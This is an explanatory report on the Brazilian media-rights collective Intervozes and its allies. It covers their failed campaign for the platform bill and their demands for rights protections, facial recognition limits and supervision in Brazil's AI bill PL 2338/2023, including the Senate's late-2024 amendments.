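# Intervozes and the campaign for strong rights protections in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

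## Intervozes and its earlier campaign to regulate platforms

Intervozes – Coletivo Brasil de Comunicação Social is a Brazilian non-profit collective that campaigns for the right to communication and for democratic media. It is one of the civil-society groups calling for strong rights protections in PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence ("the AI bill"), mostly in joint texts with allies. Intervozes and its allies developed many of these arguments during their unsuccessful campaign, between 2020 and 2023, to pass PL 2630/2020 ("the platform bill"), a bill on the duties of social networks and messaging services that Brazilians know as the "fake news bill".

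A committee of jurists appointed by the Senate in 2022 wrote the first draft of the AI bill. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, the same month the platform bill collapsed. A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, then reworked the text. Its rapporteur, the legislator who writes a committee's report and new text, was Eduardo Gomes. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where a Special Committee took it up with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

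### The collective and the coalition

Intervozes began in 2003 among activists and media workers who objected to how few companies controlled Brazil's television, radio and press. The group started with mass media and later moved on to the internet, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which it belongs.

Intervozes's central idea is a right to communication, which includes having the means to be heard as well as the protection from being silenced that freedom of expression usually provides in law. According to Luminate, a foundation that funds Intervozes, the group considers a society democratic only when the different voices, opinions, cultures and races in it have space to express themselves. On this view, a company that dominates the airwaves can narrow public speech much as a censor can, and regulation may widen it. Veridiana Alimonti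 and Bia Barbosa, then members of Intervozes, told APC soon after the group joined its network that Brazilians often repeat the media companies' claim that regulation harms free expression "instead of enhancing it".

The same interview illustrates the group's methods. In 2006 Intervozes and federal prosecutors sued a television channel over human rights violations and won airtime for a reply, which became 30 programmes showing more than 400 videos by independent producers. In 2009 it helped coordinate the first National Conference on Communication, which had more than 30,000 participants. In 2013 and 2014, while Congress debated the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, Intervozes kept a permanent representative in Brasília and sent daily news from Congress to the organisations campaigning outside.

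Members govern the collective through a general assembly. Intervozes' *Chegue Chegando* (2026), a briefing for the January 2026 assembly, lists a seven-person board, a fiscal council of three and an executive coordination of nine people spread across the country. It also includes a question for members about whether they need a board. Intervozes gets its money largely from foundations. The briefing reports a new two-year project with the Open Society Foundations, the return of the Instituto Clima e Sociedade as a funder, and talks to renew support from Luminate, which had committed US$290,000 over 23 months from 2023 and US$400,000 in total. The renewed grant would pay for continued political advocacy and a website that tracks efforts to confront the big technology companies.

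The people running Intervozes change, which matters for deciding who speaks for it. *Caminhos para a luta pelo direito à comunicação no Brasil* (Martins, 2015), a handbook published by Intervozes, lists eleven board members for 2015–16, only two of whom held office in the collective in January 2026. The programme printed in Brasil de Fato's *Fórum Nacional pela Democratização da Comunicação realiza 25ª Plenária Nacional* (2024) lists Ana Mielke as an Intervozes coordinator, but she had left by the time of the 2026 briefing.

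Much of what Intervozes has supported on digital policy appeared under the name of Coalizão Direitos na Rede ("the coalition"), a digital rights alliance formed in July 2016 out of the Marco Civil campaign. The coalition has 43 member organisations, including Intervozes (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2026), down from 56 in 2023. It works "horizontally", with no member above the others. Working groups, including one on platforms and one on AI, prepare positions, and an executive secretariat handles contacts. Intervozes told its members that it took an active part in the coalition's planning and decisions during 2025.

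A coalition note usually ends with a list of all members. Intervozes' name on such a list shows that it belonged to the coalition, but not that it wrote the note or would have put each point the same way. Open letters differ because organisations sign them individually. Texts of both kinds exist on the platform bill, along with one paper by Intervozes alone.

### Three years of objections and amendments

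The first objections concerned liability. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform was liable for its users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order to remove them, with a few exceptions. In a May 2020 statement that Intervozes posted on its website, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) objected that the platform bill would undo this rule without mentioning it. The bill listed forbidden content and practices, required companies to police them and penalized those that did not, which would in practice make companies liable for other people's posts.

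The companies also opposed the bill, and at this stage their objections overlapped with the campaigners'. In *Nota sobre o relatório do Senador Angelo Coronel* (2020), Facebook, Google, Twitter and WhatsApp called the Senate text of June 2020 a project for the mass collection of personal data. The Senate passed the bill within days. In September, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) still opposed the clauses requiring users to identify themselves, warning that simple complaints could trigger large-scale identification. It also objected to giving platforms "police power" over their users.

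That same month, Intervozes set out its own views in *Contribuições ao debate sobre regulação de publicidade e remuneração por direitos autorais* (2020). The paper responded to an alliance of broadcasters, newspapers and advertising agencies that wanted to add clauses in their own interest. Intervozes wrote it after meeting the alliance and talking with internet companies. It agreed that platforms should sell advertising aimed at Brazilians through a Brazilian office, so that the state could tax it and a court could find out who had paid. But it wanted the rule to cover every seller of advertising, and it rejected a proposal to extend the 1965 advertising law to platforms. That law allows media outlets to return part of the price, generally 20%, to the agency that places an advertisement, which Intervozes said favours the largest outlets.

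The media companies wanted platforms to be liable for any damage caused by paid or "boosted" posts. Intervozes replied that no Brazilian law held a newspaper or television station directly responsible for an abusive advertisement, and that the same rule should apply to platforms and media companies. Its one concession to the difference between the businesses was that a platform should share the liability if it failed to identify the buyer.

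The most consequential part was the media alliance's proposal that social networks, search engines and messaging services pay for the journalism they use. Intervozes called the idea relevant but opposed settling it in this bill and wanted a separate debate on copyright. It argued that large outlets would be best placed to negotiate the complex deals required, so a measure against disinformation might concentrate audience and money even further and reduce the number of voices in the media. Brazil also lacked the bodies needed to collect and distribute the payments, and journalists, whom the media companies claimed to be helping, had not publicly asked for the clause.

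Intervozes lost that argument for the time being. Orlando Silva, the rapporteur in the Chamber, put a payment clause in his 2021 text, and the clause brought the bill a powerful ally. *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"*, by Laura Scofield and Natalia Viana of the investigative outlet Agência Pública, reports that Globo, the country's dominant media group, then backed the bill fully. Intervozes was now supporting a bill with a clause it had argued against, alongside the kind of company it had been founded to oppose.

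Jonas Valente, signing as a member of Intervozes, assessed the new text in a newspaper column in November 2021. He welcomed the removal of a Senate provision for tracing chains of private messages, the inclusion of search engines, and rules requiring platforms to notify users whose posts they restricted and hear their appeals. He also approved of giving oversight to the Comitê Gestor da Internet (CGI.br), a 21-seat committee in which government, companies, academics and civil society set guidelines for the Brazilian internet. His main complaint was that companies would write their own codes of conduct and the committee would only certify them. He repeated the case against the payment clause and worried that a new crime of spreading falsehoods through coordinated mass messaging would invite abuse. The column gave his own view, but he attributed the call for further changes to Intervozes and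 the coalition.

The March 2022 version of PL 2630/20 extended parliamentary immunity to social media. ITS Rio's *9 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022) pointed out that this would make it harder for platforms to moderate what deputies and senators posted. The newspaper publishers' association, ANJ, defended the clause in *Mitos e Verdades* (2022) as a way to stop platforms from removing elected politicians' content. Neither Intervozes' 2020 paper nor Valente's column discusses immunity, and no statement by the collective on the clause is known.

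### The spring of 2023

The bill had stalled by 8 January 2023, when supporters of the defeated president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the buildings of Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidency. The new government then treated platform regulation as urgent. By April, Silva's text had 66 articles, according to IDP (2023), a law school's research group. It applied to social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than 10 million users in Brazil. They would have to publish transparency reports, share responsibility for misleading advertising, pay for journalism and, in some circumstances, be liable for what users posted. The text also followed the European Union's Digital Services Act in requiring them to assess and reduce the systemic risks created by their services and algorithms.

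Intervozes signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta Aberta* (2023) of 20 April in its own name, alongside the coalition. The signatories thought the platform bill could still be improved but wanted the Chamber to pass it urgently. They argued that after 27 technical meetings and testimony from more than 150 experts, further delay would serve to bury the debate. They also argued that new duties had to be balanced against free expression, and warned that simply ordering platforms to moderate content could lead to wrongful removals and give private companies still more power over what people see.

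It was still undecided who would supervise the platforms. Anatel, the telecommunications agency, had offered to do it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Órgão independente de supervisão das plataformas é essencial* (2023) rejected the offer, arguing that Anatel had no expertise in online content, had failed to enforce telephone companies' obligations and had a record of favouring the firms it regulated. The coalition, which lists Intervozes as a member, asked for a new autonomous body with its own budget, linked to a decision-making council drawn from several sectors of society. The proposal went beyond the arrangement that Valente had praised in 2021, but both would avoid leaving supervision to ministers or companies alone.

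The Chamber approved urgent treatment of the bill on 25 April and set the vote for 2 May. Scofield and Viana reconstruct the intervening week using entry logs, internal messages and interviews with lobbyists. YouTube told its video makers that the bill could force it to take down large amounts of legitimate content and urged them to speak up. Google spent more than US$350,000 on advertisements between 27 April and 2 May, and on 1 May it told users on its search page that the bill could "worsen your internet experience". The government's consumer office ordered Google to make changes or be fined US$175,000 an hour.

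Meta lobbied the Evangelical caucus, one of the largest blocs in Congress. Its lobbyists gave a deputy a paper predicting that platforms would have to remove Bible verses, among them Leviticus 20:13 on sex between men. Preachers and religious media repeated the warning. Opponents of the bill counted 236 deputies in favour and 193 against on their website on 26 April; three days later they counted 223 in favour and 228 against. The bill did not have the votes to pass, and on 2 May Silva asked for it to be taken off the agenda. The Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, agreed.

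It is harder to say how much of this the companies caused. The count came from a hostile site that changed a deputy's entry when the deputy posted a new position, and several of the lobbyists who told the story had reason to claim credit, since blocking a bill can earn them a bonus. But both deputies and Meta insiders described the Evangelical mobilisation as decisive. A week after the cancelled vote, Telegram sent all its Brazilian users a message announcing the end of freedom of expression. JOTA's *O caso Telegram* (2023) granted that a company has every right to oppose a bill, but treated the message as itself a form of disinformation. Lira filed a criminal complaint against representatives of Google and Telegram, but the investigation stalled.

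### Was it a censorship bill?

Opponents had other arguments besides the Bible verses. Livres' *PL da Censura ameaça a liberdade de expressão e amplia insegurança jurídica* (2023), a technical note by a liberal political movement, argued that a committee with power to approve rules of conduct for social networks would give the state too much say over speech, and that vague wording would leave companies unsure of their duties. Lobbyists argued that a company facing heavy fines for leaving illegal posts online, and little penalty for deleting lawful ones, would delete too much. In the transcript of 2 May, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), one deputy described the whole affair as a fight over market share on Globo's behalf.

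Intervozes and the coalition had raised some of these objections themselves in 2020, when the coalition opposed indirect liability and Intervozes warned that the payment clause could favour big media. But they disputed the conclusion. They wanted to address excessive removal through notice to users, a right of appeal and an independent supervisor, because without a law companies would go on deleting and promoting posts by private rules that outsiders could not check. On religion, Coalizão Direitos na Rede replied in its *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023) that the bill's safeguards against discrimination had to be read together with religious freedom, which, like free expression, does not exempt anyone from responsibility for harm. These are reasonable answers, but they depended on an independent supervisor that the Chamber had not agreed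 to create.

Intervozes signed its fullest reply to the accusation of censorship on 6 February 2025, in a letter with eight other organisations to Pedro Vaca, the special rapporteur for freedom of expression of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, before his visit to Brazil. In the letter, ARTIGO 19's *Carta Conjunta de organizações da sociedade civil brasileira* (2025), they accused the far right of using free expression as a weapon, in isolation from every other human right, to escape responsibility for attacks on democracy. They also admitted that existing restrictions on speech in Brazil made the accusation of censorship easier to believe. Brazil still has criminal defamation and a crime of insulting public officials, and its courts let powerful people target journalists with repeated lawsuits; one monitoring project had found 84 such campaigns, comprising 654 cases, in 15 years.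 They argued that clear rules grounded in human rights, online as well as offline, would protect the people whom both the law and the platforms tend to silence.

### After the defeat, and on to AI

Silva kept negotiating for some weeks and considered dropping the payments to journalists and artists. In April 2024, Lira declared that the text would not go forward and announced a working group to start again, but the group achieved nothing. The Supreme Court changed the rules instead in June 2025, when it held Article 19 of the Marco Civil partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for illegal posts after a user's notice, without a court order, though defamation claims still require one. They must act on their own initiative against the mass spread of the most serious illegal content, and the court presumes them liable for illegal material in paid advertisements and boosted posts.

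On boosted posts, the ruling is stricter than Intervozes's 2020 proposal, which would have put platforms, newspapers and broadcasters under the same rule. The ruling created no supervisory body or council. Later in 2025, Congress passed a separate law to protect children online, Bill 2628. The opinion piece *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais* (Görgen, 2025) says this happened after the court's decision, pressure from the United States and a scandal over the exploitation of minors on social media converged. Right-wing politicians called both the ruling and the law censorship.

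By then the people who had fought over platforms were already fighting over AI. A panel at the June 2024 meeting of the national forum for democratic media covered platforms and emerging technologies together, with Mielke representing Intervozes, Paula Guedes the coalition's AI working group and João Brant the federal government. Opponents of platform regulation also opposed the AI bill. In late 2024 Brasil de Fato attributed a failed attempt to hold a committee vote on the bill to technology companies, right-wing parties and a new opponent, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Brazil's main industry lobby. Scofield and Viana report that Meta's lobbyists complained about the AI bill, among other proposals, when they received Bolsonaro at their Brasília office in April 2025. Sóstenes Cavalcante, who leads Bolsonaro's party in the Chamber, told the reporters that technology companies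 now came to him whenever a bill threatened their interests.

Several demands from the platform campaign carried over to the debate on the AI bill. The duty to assess a platform's risks corresponds to the AI bill's algorithmic impact assessments, and the safeguards against discrimination correspond to its rules on biased systems. The AI bill gives the coordinating role in supervision to the data protection authority, ANPD, whose creation the coalition had campaigned for between 2018 and 2020. Payment for content, a side issue in the platform bill, became one of the main disputes over the AI bill because AI models are trained on other people's work. In 2020 Intervozes had discussed it as payment for text and data mining, and had asked lawmakers to decide first which uses, including research, should stay free of copyright.

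## The rights and duties that Intervozes and its allies defend

Intervozes has no known article-by-article reading of the AI bill of its own. The detailed demands come from the coalition and groups that work with it. The bill's article numbers changed between drafts, and the current ones come from the text the Senate approved in December 2024. That text was still before the Chamber in November 2026, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

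That text regulates the companies and public bodies that develop, distribute or use AI systems. It bans systems of excessive risk, allows high-risk systems if those responsible for them meet extra duties, and imposes only a few general obligations for all other systems. A separate chapter sets out the rights of people affected by these systems. The coalition calls the existence of that chapter non-negotiable.

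### Rights against any AI system

Article 5 gives three rights to any person or group affected by an AI system, whatever the system's level of risk. People must be able to learn, free of charge and in plain terms, that they are dealing with an automated system, unless it serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. They keep their rights under the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law. They also have a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination, and to have biased systems corrected. This includes indirect bias, for example when a lender's software has no data on race but rejects Black applicants more often because it relies on their addresses.

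Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a series of papers written for the Chamber's Special Committee in August 2025, sets the coalition's proposed changes beside the Senate's wording. In the edition on rights, the coalition asks that people also be told what a system can and cannot do. Companies would have to tell users prominently when using their data to train AI, and let them refuse. The second demand stems from a complaint the coalition made in an October 2024 leaflet, *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos*, that Instagram had informed its European users about such training and given them a choice, but had not done the same for Brazilians.

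The Senate's text requires simple, age-appropriate language in systems aimed at vulnerable groups. The coalition would extend this requirement to every system that affects these groups, since children also use products not designed for them. It would also add a right to human involvement in the decisions of any AI system, which is a much larger change because the Senate's text limits human review to high-risk systems.

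### Explanation, challenge and human review

Article 6 applies only to high-risk systems. A person affected by one can ask for an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, challenge the result, and have a human review it. Under Article 7, the explanation must be free, in plain language and within a reasonable time. Recruitment software is on the high-risk list, so a job applicant it rejects could ask why, challenge the rejection and have a person review the application.

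The original bill had offered these protections more widely. Its list of rights, reproduced in a technical note written for the coalition (Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira, 2023), gave an explanation to anyone affected by an AI system and let people contest any decision with legal or otherwise significant effects. In 2025 the coalition asked for a compromise that would let people use the Article 6 rights against any system once they had shown danger or actual harm. This has a practical weakness, since a person may need the explanation to show the harm.

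The coalition also wants to delete a clause under which companies implement these rights "considering the state of the art". In its view, developers who cannot provide even a minimal explanation of a system should not release it. Companies often answer that modern AI is a "black box" whose results nobody can trace. Azevedo and colleagues consider this claim a convenient way to protect trade secrets and avoid responsibility. They note that an auditor can look for groups missing from the training data, or send automated accounts to a music service and check whether it recommends fewer women. These methods are good for finding a pattern of bias, but they would not give an individual applicant the explanation Article 6 promises of why the software rejected her.

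Article 8 requires human supervision of high-risk systems by people able to understand them and intervene. A company can avoid this by proving that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and adopting effective alternatives. The coalition would keep the system off the market in both cases. The case for doing so is strong when supervision is impossible and the stakes are high, but weaker when supervision would just take too much effort and another safeguard works as well, because the coalition's wording would forbid that system too.

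### Assessing a system before use

These added rights all depend on how a system is classified. Under Article 12, the company or public body responsible for a system "may" carry out a preliminary assessment of its level of risk. The bill treats this as good practice and rewards it, for instance with priority when the authorities check that a system complies. The coalition wants to change "may" to "shall". Its October 2024 leaflet, which described the draft of 4 July, had presented the assessment as mandatory before a system reached the market.

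Skipping the assessment does not remove a system from the high-risk list in Article 14, which includes critical infrastructure, school admissions, hiring and dismissal, self-driving vehicles in public areas, and eligibility for public services. But a company that never checks may not realise it has duties, and a regulator will have fewer documents to examine. Articles 15 and 16 let the SIA, the national supervision system that the bill would create, add new uses to the list after public participation and a study of the effects. Coalizão Direitos na Rede defends this power in the risk edition of its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) and asks for two uses to be put back on the list: credit scoring and recommender systems, which choose what users see on platforms.

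The preliminary assessment only determines a system's risk category. If the system is high-risk, Article 25 requires the developer or the organisation using it, depending on their roles, to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. This assessment documents whose rights the system may harm, how badly, and what will reduce the harm. It must be done before the system goes on the market, and its conclusions are public except for trade secrets.

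Azevedo and colleagues asked for more openness from government. A public body would publish the assessment on its website without waiting for a request, along with the supplier, the price, who can see the data, how much energy the system uses and how to contest it. If the code was a trade secret, the body would at least disclose the type of algorithm and its inputs and outputs, and bring in outside experts to audit it. They based these proposals on Brazil's access to information law and on the Constitution, which requires public bodies to act openly and gives everyone a right to receive information from them.

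### Liability and supervision

An earlier AI bill, which the Chamber passed in 2021, would have made victims prove that a company was at fault. Azevedo and colleagues objected that victims are the people least able to prove this, since even developers cannot always predict how their systems will behave.

The Senate's text mostly relies on existing law on liability. Under Article 35, consumers can use the Consumer Protection Code, which generally makes businesses liable without proof of fault. Under Article 36, the Civil Code governs other cases, and courts must consider how autonomous and risky the system was. Article 37 shifts the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is in a weak position or when the system's workings make proof excessively difficult. This resolves much of the 2023 objection. The consumer institute Idec (2024) had asked the Senate to go further by imposing liability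 regardless of fault for every AI system and letting victims claim the full amount from any company involved. That was Idec's own position, and Intervozes has made no known statement on the liability rules.

Unlike the platform bill, the AI bill specifies who will supervise compliance. Article 45 creates the SIA, which ANPD coordinates, while existing regulators keep control of AI in their own sectors. Under Article 50, fines can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation.

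Azevedo and colleagues wanted this supervisor to be able to audit a system despite trade secrecy, order a company to submit to an independent audit, and give accredited research institutions access to audit data. They would allow it access to trade secrets only when it had a well-founded suspicion of a violation and strictly needed the information. Without some power of inspection, the supervisor would have to rely on assessments written by the companies it supervises.

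### Prohibited uses

Article 13 would ban some uses of AI outright, including manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways that cause harm, predicting from someone's personality or past whether they will commit a crime, making child sexual abuse material, and government scoring of citizens that unfairly decides their access to services. It would also ban autonomous weapons. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its allies had called the draft's rules on such weapons surprisingly permissive.

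For several of these uses, the ban applies only to systems made or used "with the purpose of" causing the result. The coalition objects that purpose is hard to prove, and that the wording would not cover a tool that produces child abuse images unless someone built it for that. It wants to ban systems that "enable" such material. Taken literally, this could cover almost any image generator, because users can misuse general tools. The coalition would also keep a clause requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses, which seems better suited to preventing such misuse.

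The Senate's text contradicts itself on predictive policing. Article 13 prohibits assessing the risk that a person will offend, but Article 14 lists profiling people to predict offences as a high-risk use, which is legal. The coalition would prohibit this use, along with most systems that are supposed to read emotions from faces. It argues that facial expressions differ between people and cultures, and that crime prediction repeats the racism in police records. It cites an investigation by the American news outlet ProPublica into COMPAS, software that rated defendants' risk of reoffending. According to Azevedo and colleagues, COMPAS overstated the risk for Black people.

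### The dispute over facial recognition

The longest argument concerns live facial recognition. Article 13 prohibits remote biometric identification, in real time, in spaces open to the public. It then allows it in four situations:

- to gather evidence in a criminal case, with a judge's prior approval, when there are reasonable signs of guilt and no other means of proof;
- to look for crime victims and missing people, or to respond to a serious and imminent threat to life or safety;
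- to deal with a person caught committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other restrictions ordered by a court.

The original bill was stricter in one respect, because it allowed continuous biometric identification for public security only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation. In the later version, only the first of the four exceptions requires a judge's prior approval.

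The coalition wants a ban without exceptions on police use of facial recognition, and campaigns for it as a member of Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"). André Fernandes, who represents a Recife technology law institute in the coalition, told Brasil de Fato in late 2024 that the technology was especially dangerous in public security. The campaign and the coalition argue in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) that the bill's exceptions cover every current police use of facial recognition in Brazil.

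Part of their case is that camera systems misidentify people. In April 2025, São Paulo's camera network misidentified an 80-year-old man as a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. In Sergipe, cameras misidentified the same woman twice at one event. Azevedo and colleagues cite tests by police in Wales, one of which produced almost 2,500 alerts, with more than nine in ten pointing to an innocent person.

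A fairly accurate system can still produce such figures, because hardly anyone in a crowd is wanted. Suppose cameras scan 20,000 spectators, ten of them fugitives, and wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. Even if they find all ten fugitives, they will also flag about 20 innocent people, and two alerts in three will be wrong.

These mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Negri and Winter, in *Falhas da regulamentação da inteligência artificial no combate à discriminação algorítmica*, conclude that police and prosecutors cannot yet use facial recognition without demographic bias. Both the coalition and Azevedo and colleagues rely on a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial systems performed best on white men. But that study tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches a face to a list of wanted people, and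 the products are now old. The Brazilian cases are more relevant, but they are individual reports and do not give an error rate.

The campaigners also argue that searching every face in a public place treats the whole population as suspects, and that people who know the state can identify them anywhere may stay away from a protest. More accurate cameras make this worse. The technology is also expensive. Bahia has spent R$600 million on its system since 2019, according to Transparência Brasil.

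But Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur in the Chamber, said in late 2025 that the Senate's text was "too restrictive" and would harm public security. Facial recognition has had uses that many of the bill's supporters would welcome. It helped to identify people who stormed government buildings in January 2023, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. A separate bill, PL 1828/23, would allow facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, streets and public buildings but forbid "massive" surveillance. It was on the Chamber's agenda for the week of 14 July 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*.

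The coalition's demand has changed. The 2023 technical note sought to prohibit mass surveillance with facial recognition, both live and on recorded video. The wording the coalition proposed in August 2025 would prohibit only live use for public security. It would remove the exceptions for the police, but it would also free shops and banks from the prohibition, which in the Senate's version is not limited to the state. The proposal also keeps a paragraph requiring any such use to be proportionate, which has no function if the use is illegal. By December 2025, when the rapporteur wanted looser rules, the campaign and the coalition called the technology unconstitutional but asked him for "control mechanisms and limitations".

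### A mistaken arrest at a stadium

In April 2024 police detained a man at a football stadium in Sergipe, in Brazil's north-east, after facial recognition wrongly identified him as a criminal. The coalition's leaflet, which says he is Black, uses the case to show what can happen without regulation, but the AI bill would have changed less than the leaflet suggests.

If the police were checking the crowd for people with outstanding warrants, the fourth exception would have allowed the cameras, even though the system would have scanned everybody else too. The police would have had to show that the use was proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official would have had to review the match before relying on it. That review is the safeguard most likely to have helped him, provided the official compared the two faces instead of just trusting the alert.

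The bill's text does not clearly require an impact assessment of such a system. That duty applies to high-risk systems, and Article 14 does not plainly include ordinary face matching among them. The coalition calls this a "normative limbo" because the Senate took these uses out of the prohibited category without putting them into another one. If the system had been classified as high-risk, someone would have had to study beforehand how often it misidentified Black spectators and what the police should do about those errors.

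He would have faced the same gap after his release. Under Article 5, he could have asked whether an AI system had singled him out, and complained of discrimination. He could have taken the complaint to the regulator or to court under Article 11, alone or as part of a collective case. But the rights to an explanation, to challenge the match and to have a human review it come from Article 6, and the state could argue that Article 6 covers only high-risk systems. His data protection rights could also be disputed because the LGPD largely exempts public security, although Transparência Brasil and its allies argue that the law's principles still apply.

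He would have had a claim for compensation even without an AI law, because the Constitution makes the state liable for harm that its agents cause. Existing law therefore fills part of the "regulatory vacuum" that the campaigners describe, but it lacks two important protections: a duty to test the system before using it on a crowd, and a clear right to find out why it picked the wrong man. The coalition's ban would have made the police search itself illegal. Classifying the exceptions as high-risk, a smaller change, would have given him both protections.

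### Would these duties slow innovation?

Technology companies and the industry confederation CNI argue that such duties raise costs and hold back innovation. In an open letter in July 2024, the coalition complained that business representatives at Senate hearings had "insisted on the (fallacious) argument" that regulation would impede innovation and burden startups and smaller companies. It replied that minimum rules do not prevent development and that a rights-based law could make Brazil a pioneer in responsible technology.

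*Privacidade em Pauta*, a study by the Minas Gerais industry federation (FIEMG), argues that human review of every automated decision could be expensive and complex, which justifies limiting it to high-risk systems. The study gives no figures. It also concedes that a system outside the high-risk category can significantly affect people, who may then have weaker guarantees. The LGPD already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data, but it does not require a human to conduct the review.

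The coalition's best reply is the bill's design. The bill imposes few duties on most systems and does not cover research or testing before release, so a compulsory preliminary assessment would not stop anyone from experimenting. Regulators can also reduce the duties. CGI.br, the multi-sector internet committee, noted in March 2026 that the text repeatedly provides for simpler obligations for small companies, startups and research institutions, even when their AI is high-risk.

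This answers the claim that the bill would burden innovation in general. It is less convincing for a small company with a high-risk product, which would still have to pay for assessments, documentation and supervision. Neither side has estimated those costs, and the promise of a pioneering Brazil does not address them. Some of the coalition's demands would also weaken its reply. For example, if human review applied to every AI system, costs would no longer fall mainly on the riskiest ones.

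The coalition would let small companies do a simpler preliminary assessment, or skip it, but wants them to meet the same requirements as large companies when they put a high-risk system on the market. Otherwise, it argues, large groups could leave risky development to startups and buy them later. Jonas Valente, who by then belonged to another group, Diracom, and his colleague Helena Martins raised a related concern in Brasil de Fato in November 2024. The latest Senate draft had extended the simplified rules to "public interest" projects and projects serving industrial policy, categories wide enough to include large companies.

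## What the Senate removed in late 2024, and the criticism of industry lobbying

In the two weeks before the Senate passed the AI bill, its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, made several concessions, including the simplified rules for "public interest" projects. He read a new text to the CTIA on 28 November 2024, the committee approved another version on 5 December, and the full Senate made a few more changes on 10 December. Senate transcripts from those three days list the senators behind most of the amendments he accepted. It is harder to establish who drafted those amendments, a question central to much of the argument about lobbying.

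| Date | Subject | Earlier text | Replacement | Senators behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Nov | Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary good practice | Mara Gabrilli (accepted in part) |
| 28 Nov | Large-scale use | A criterion for high risk | Deleted | Izalci Lucas |
| 28 Nov | Simplified regimes | Fewer eligible projects | Public-interest and industrial-policy projects added | None named |
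| 28 Nov | Workers | Rules on mass layoffs, human review and impact assessments | Guidelines for public policy | None named |
| 5 Dec | Recommender systems | High-risk | Off the list; any rules need a separate law | Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas |
| 5 Dec | Information integrity | A founding principle backed by rules on risk | The principle, a definition and one rule on incidents | Marcos Rogério |
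| 10 Dec | SIA, the supervision system | The bill creates it | The bill authorises the executive to create it | Esperidião Amin |

### The text of 28 November

Many changes in the November text reduced companies' obligations, though Gomes presented it as a balance between rights and innovation. He accepted parts of amendments by Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, and Laércio Oliveira that excluded from the law private, non-economic use by individuals, and research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. He also dropped the *encarregado*, a designated officer inside each company, to leave firms freer to organise their own governance.

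His reason for deleting the large-scale criterion was weak. He said most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose heavy duties on too many of them. But Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, writing in Brasil de Fato, described the criterion as large-scale implementation, which concerns how widely people use a system. Software trained on millions of hospital scans might be used in only one clinic, while a simple scoring formula could decide benefits for a whole country.

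The simplified regimes are harder to judge because regulators would have to define them. The new wording covers projects that meet the priorities of industrial, science and technology policy or help solve "Brazilian problems". Gomes said lighter obligations would encourage research and innovation. Valente and Martins replied that key duties could stop applying to many kinds of AI. They blamed the federal government as well as business. They said the government had quietly supported a protective bill until the economic and industry ministries joined the talks, and then began pressing for exceptions.

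Workers lost the most specific protections. Article 58 had included measures against mass layoffs and guaranteed human review of automated decisions affecting workers. The earlier text also involved workers in preparing impact assessments. The revised text only instructed regulators and the Labour Ministry to draw up guidelines on reducing job losses, improving health and safety, valuing collective bargaining and training staff. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, say that Gomes made these cuts in response to requests from CNI. Both work at Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation that belongs to the coalition and helped with the original draft. The transcript does not confirm CNI's role, but Valente and Martins also reported that the group was trying to remove these rules.

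Gomes then rejected changes to this position from both sides. He rejected Marcos Rogério's attempt to delete even the guidelines as "excessive bureaucracy". In the plenary, he also rejected an amendment guaranteeing human review when software disciplines or dismisses a worker, saying the executive should develop the debate first. Humberto Costa, a senator from the governing Workers' Party, had argued for such a guarantee, citing app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why.

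Those workers keep some protection under the bill. Software that manages or dismisses workers, or controls access to self-employment, is still on the high-risk list, so an affected worker can ask for an explanation and human review under Article 6. The clearer losses are the rules on mass layoffs and the workers' role in impact assessments, which no other part of the bill replaces.

### The power to add new high-risk uses

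Businesses failed to get the closed list of risks they wanted. CNI and technology companies argued that supervision should cover only risks named in the law, according to Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), an investigation by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo. The development ministry also wanted more legal certainty, although the government's official position was that regulators should be able to add systems as the technology changed.

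Gomes let regulators keep adding to the list but required them to justify each addition. In the Senate transcript of 5 December, he argued that a fixed list would become outdated and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it. Valente and Martins, who had feared that regulators would lose the power to add to the list, called that power fundamental to keeping the law up to date.

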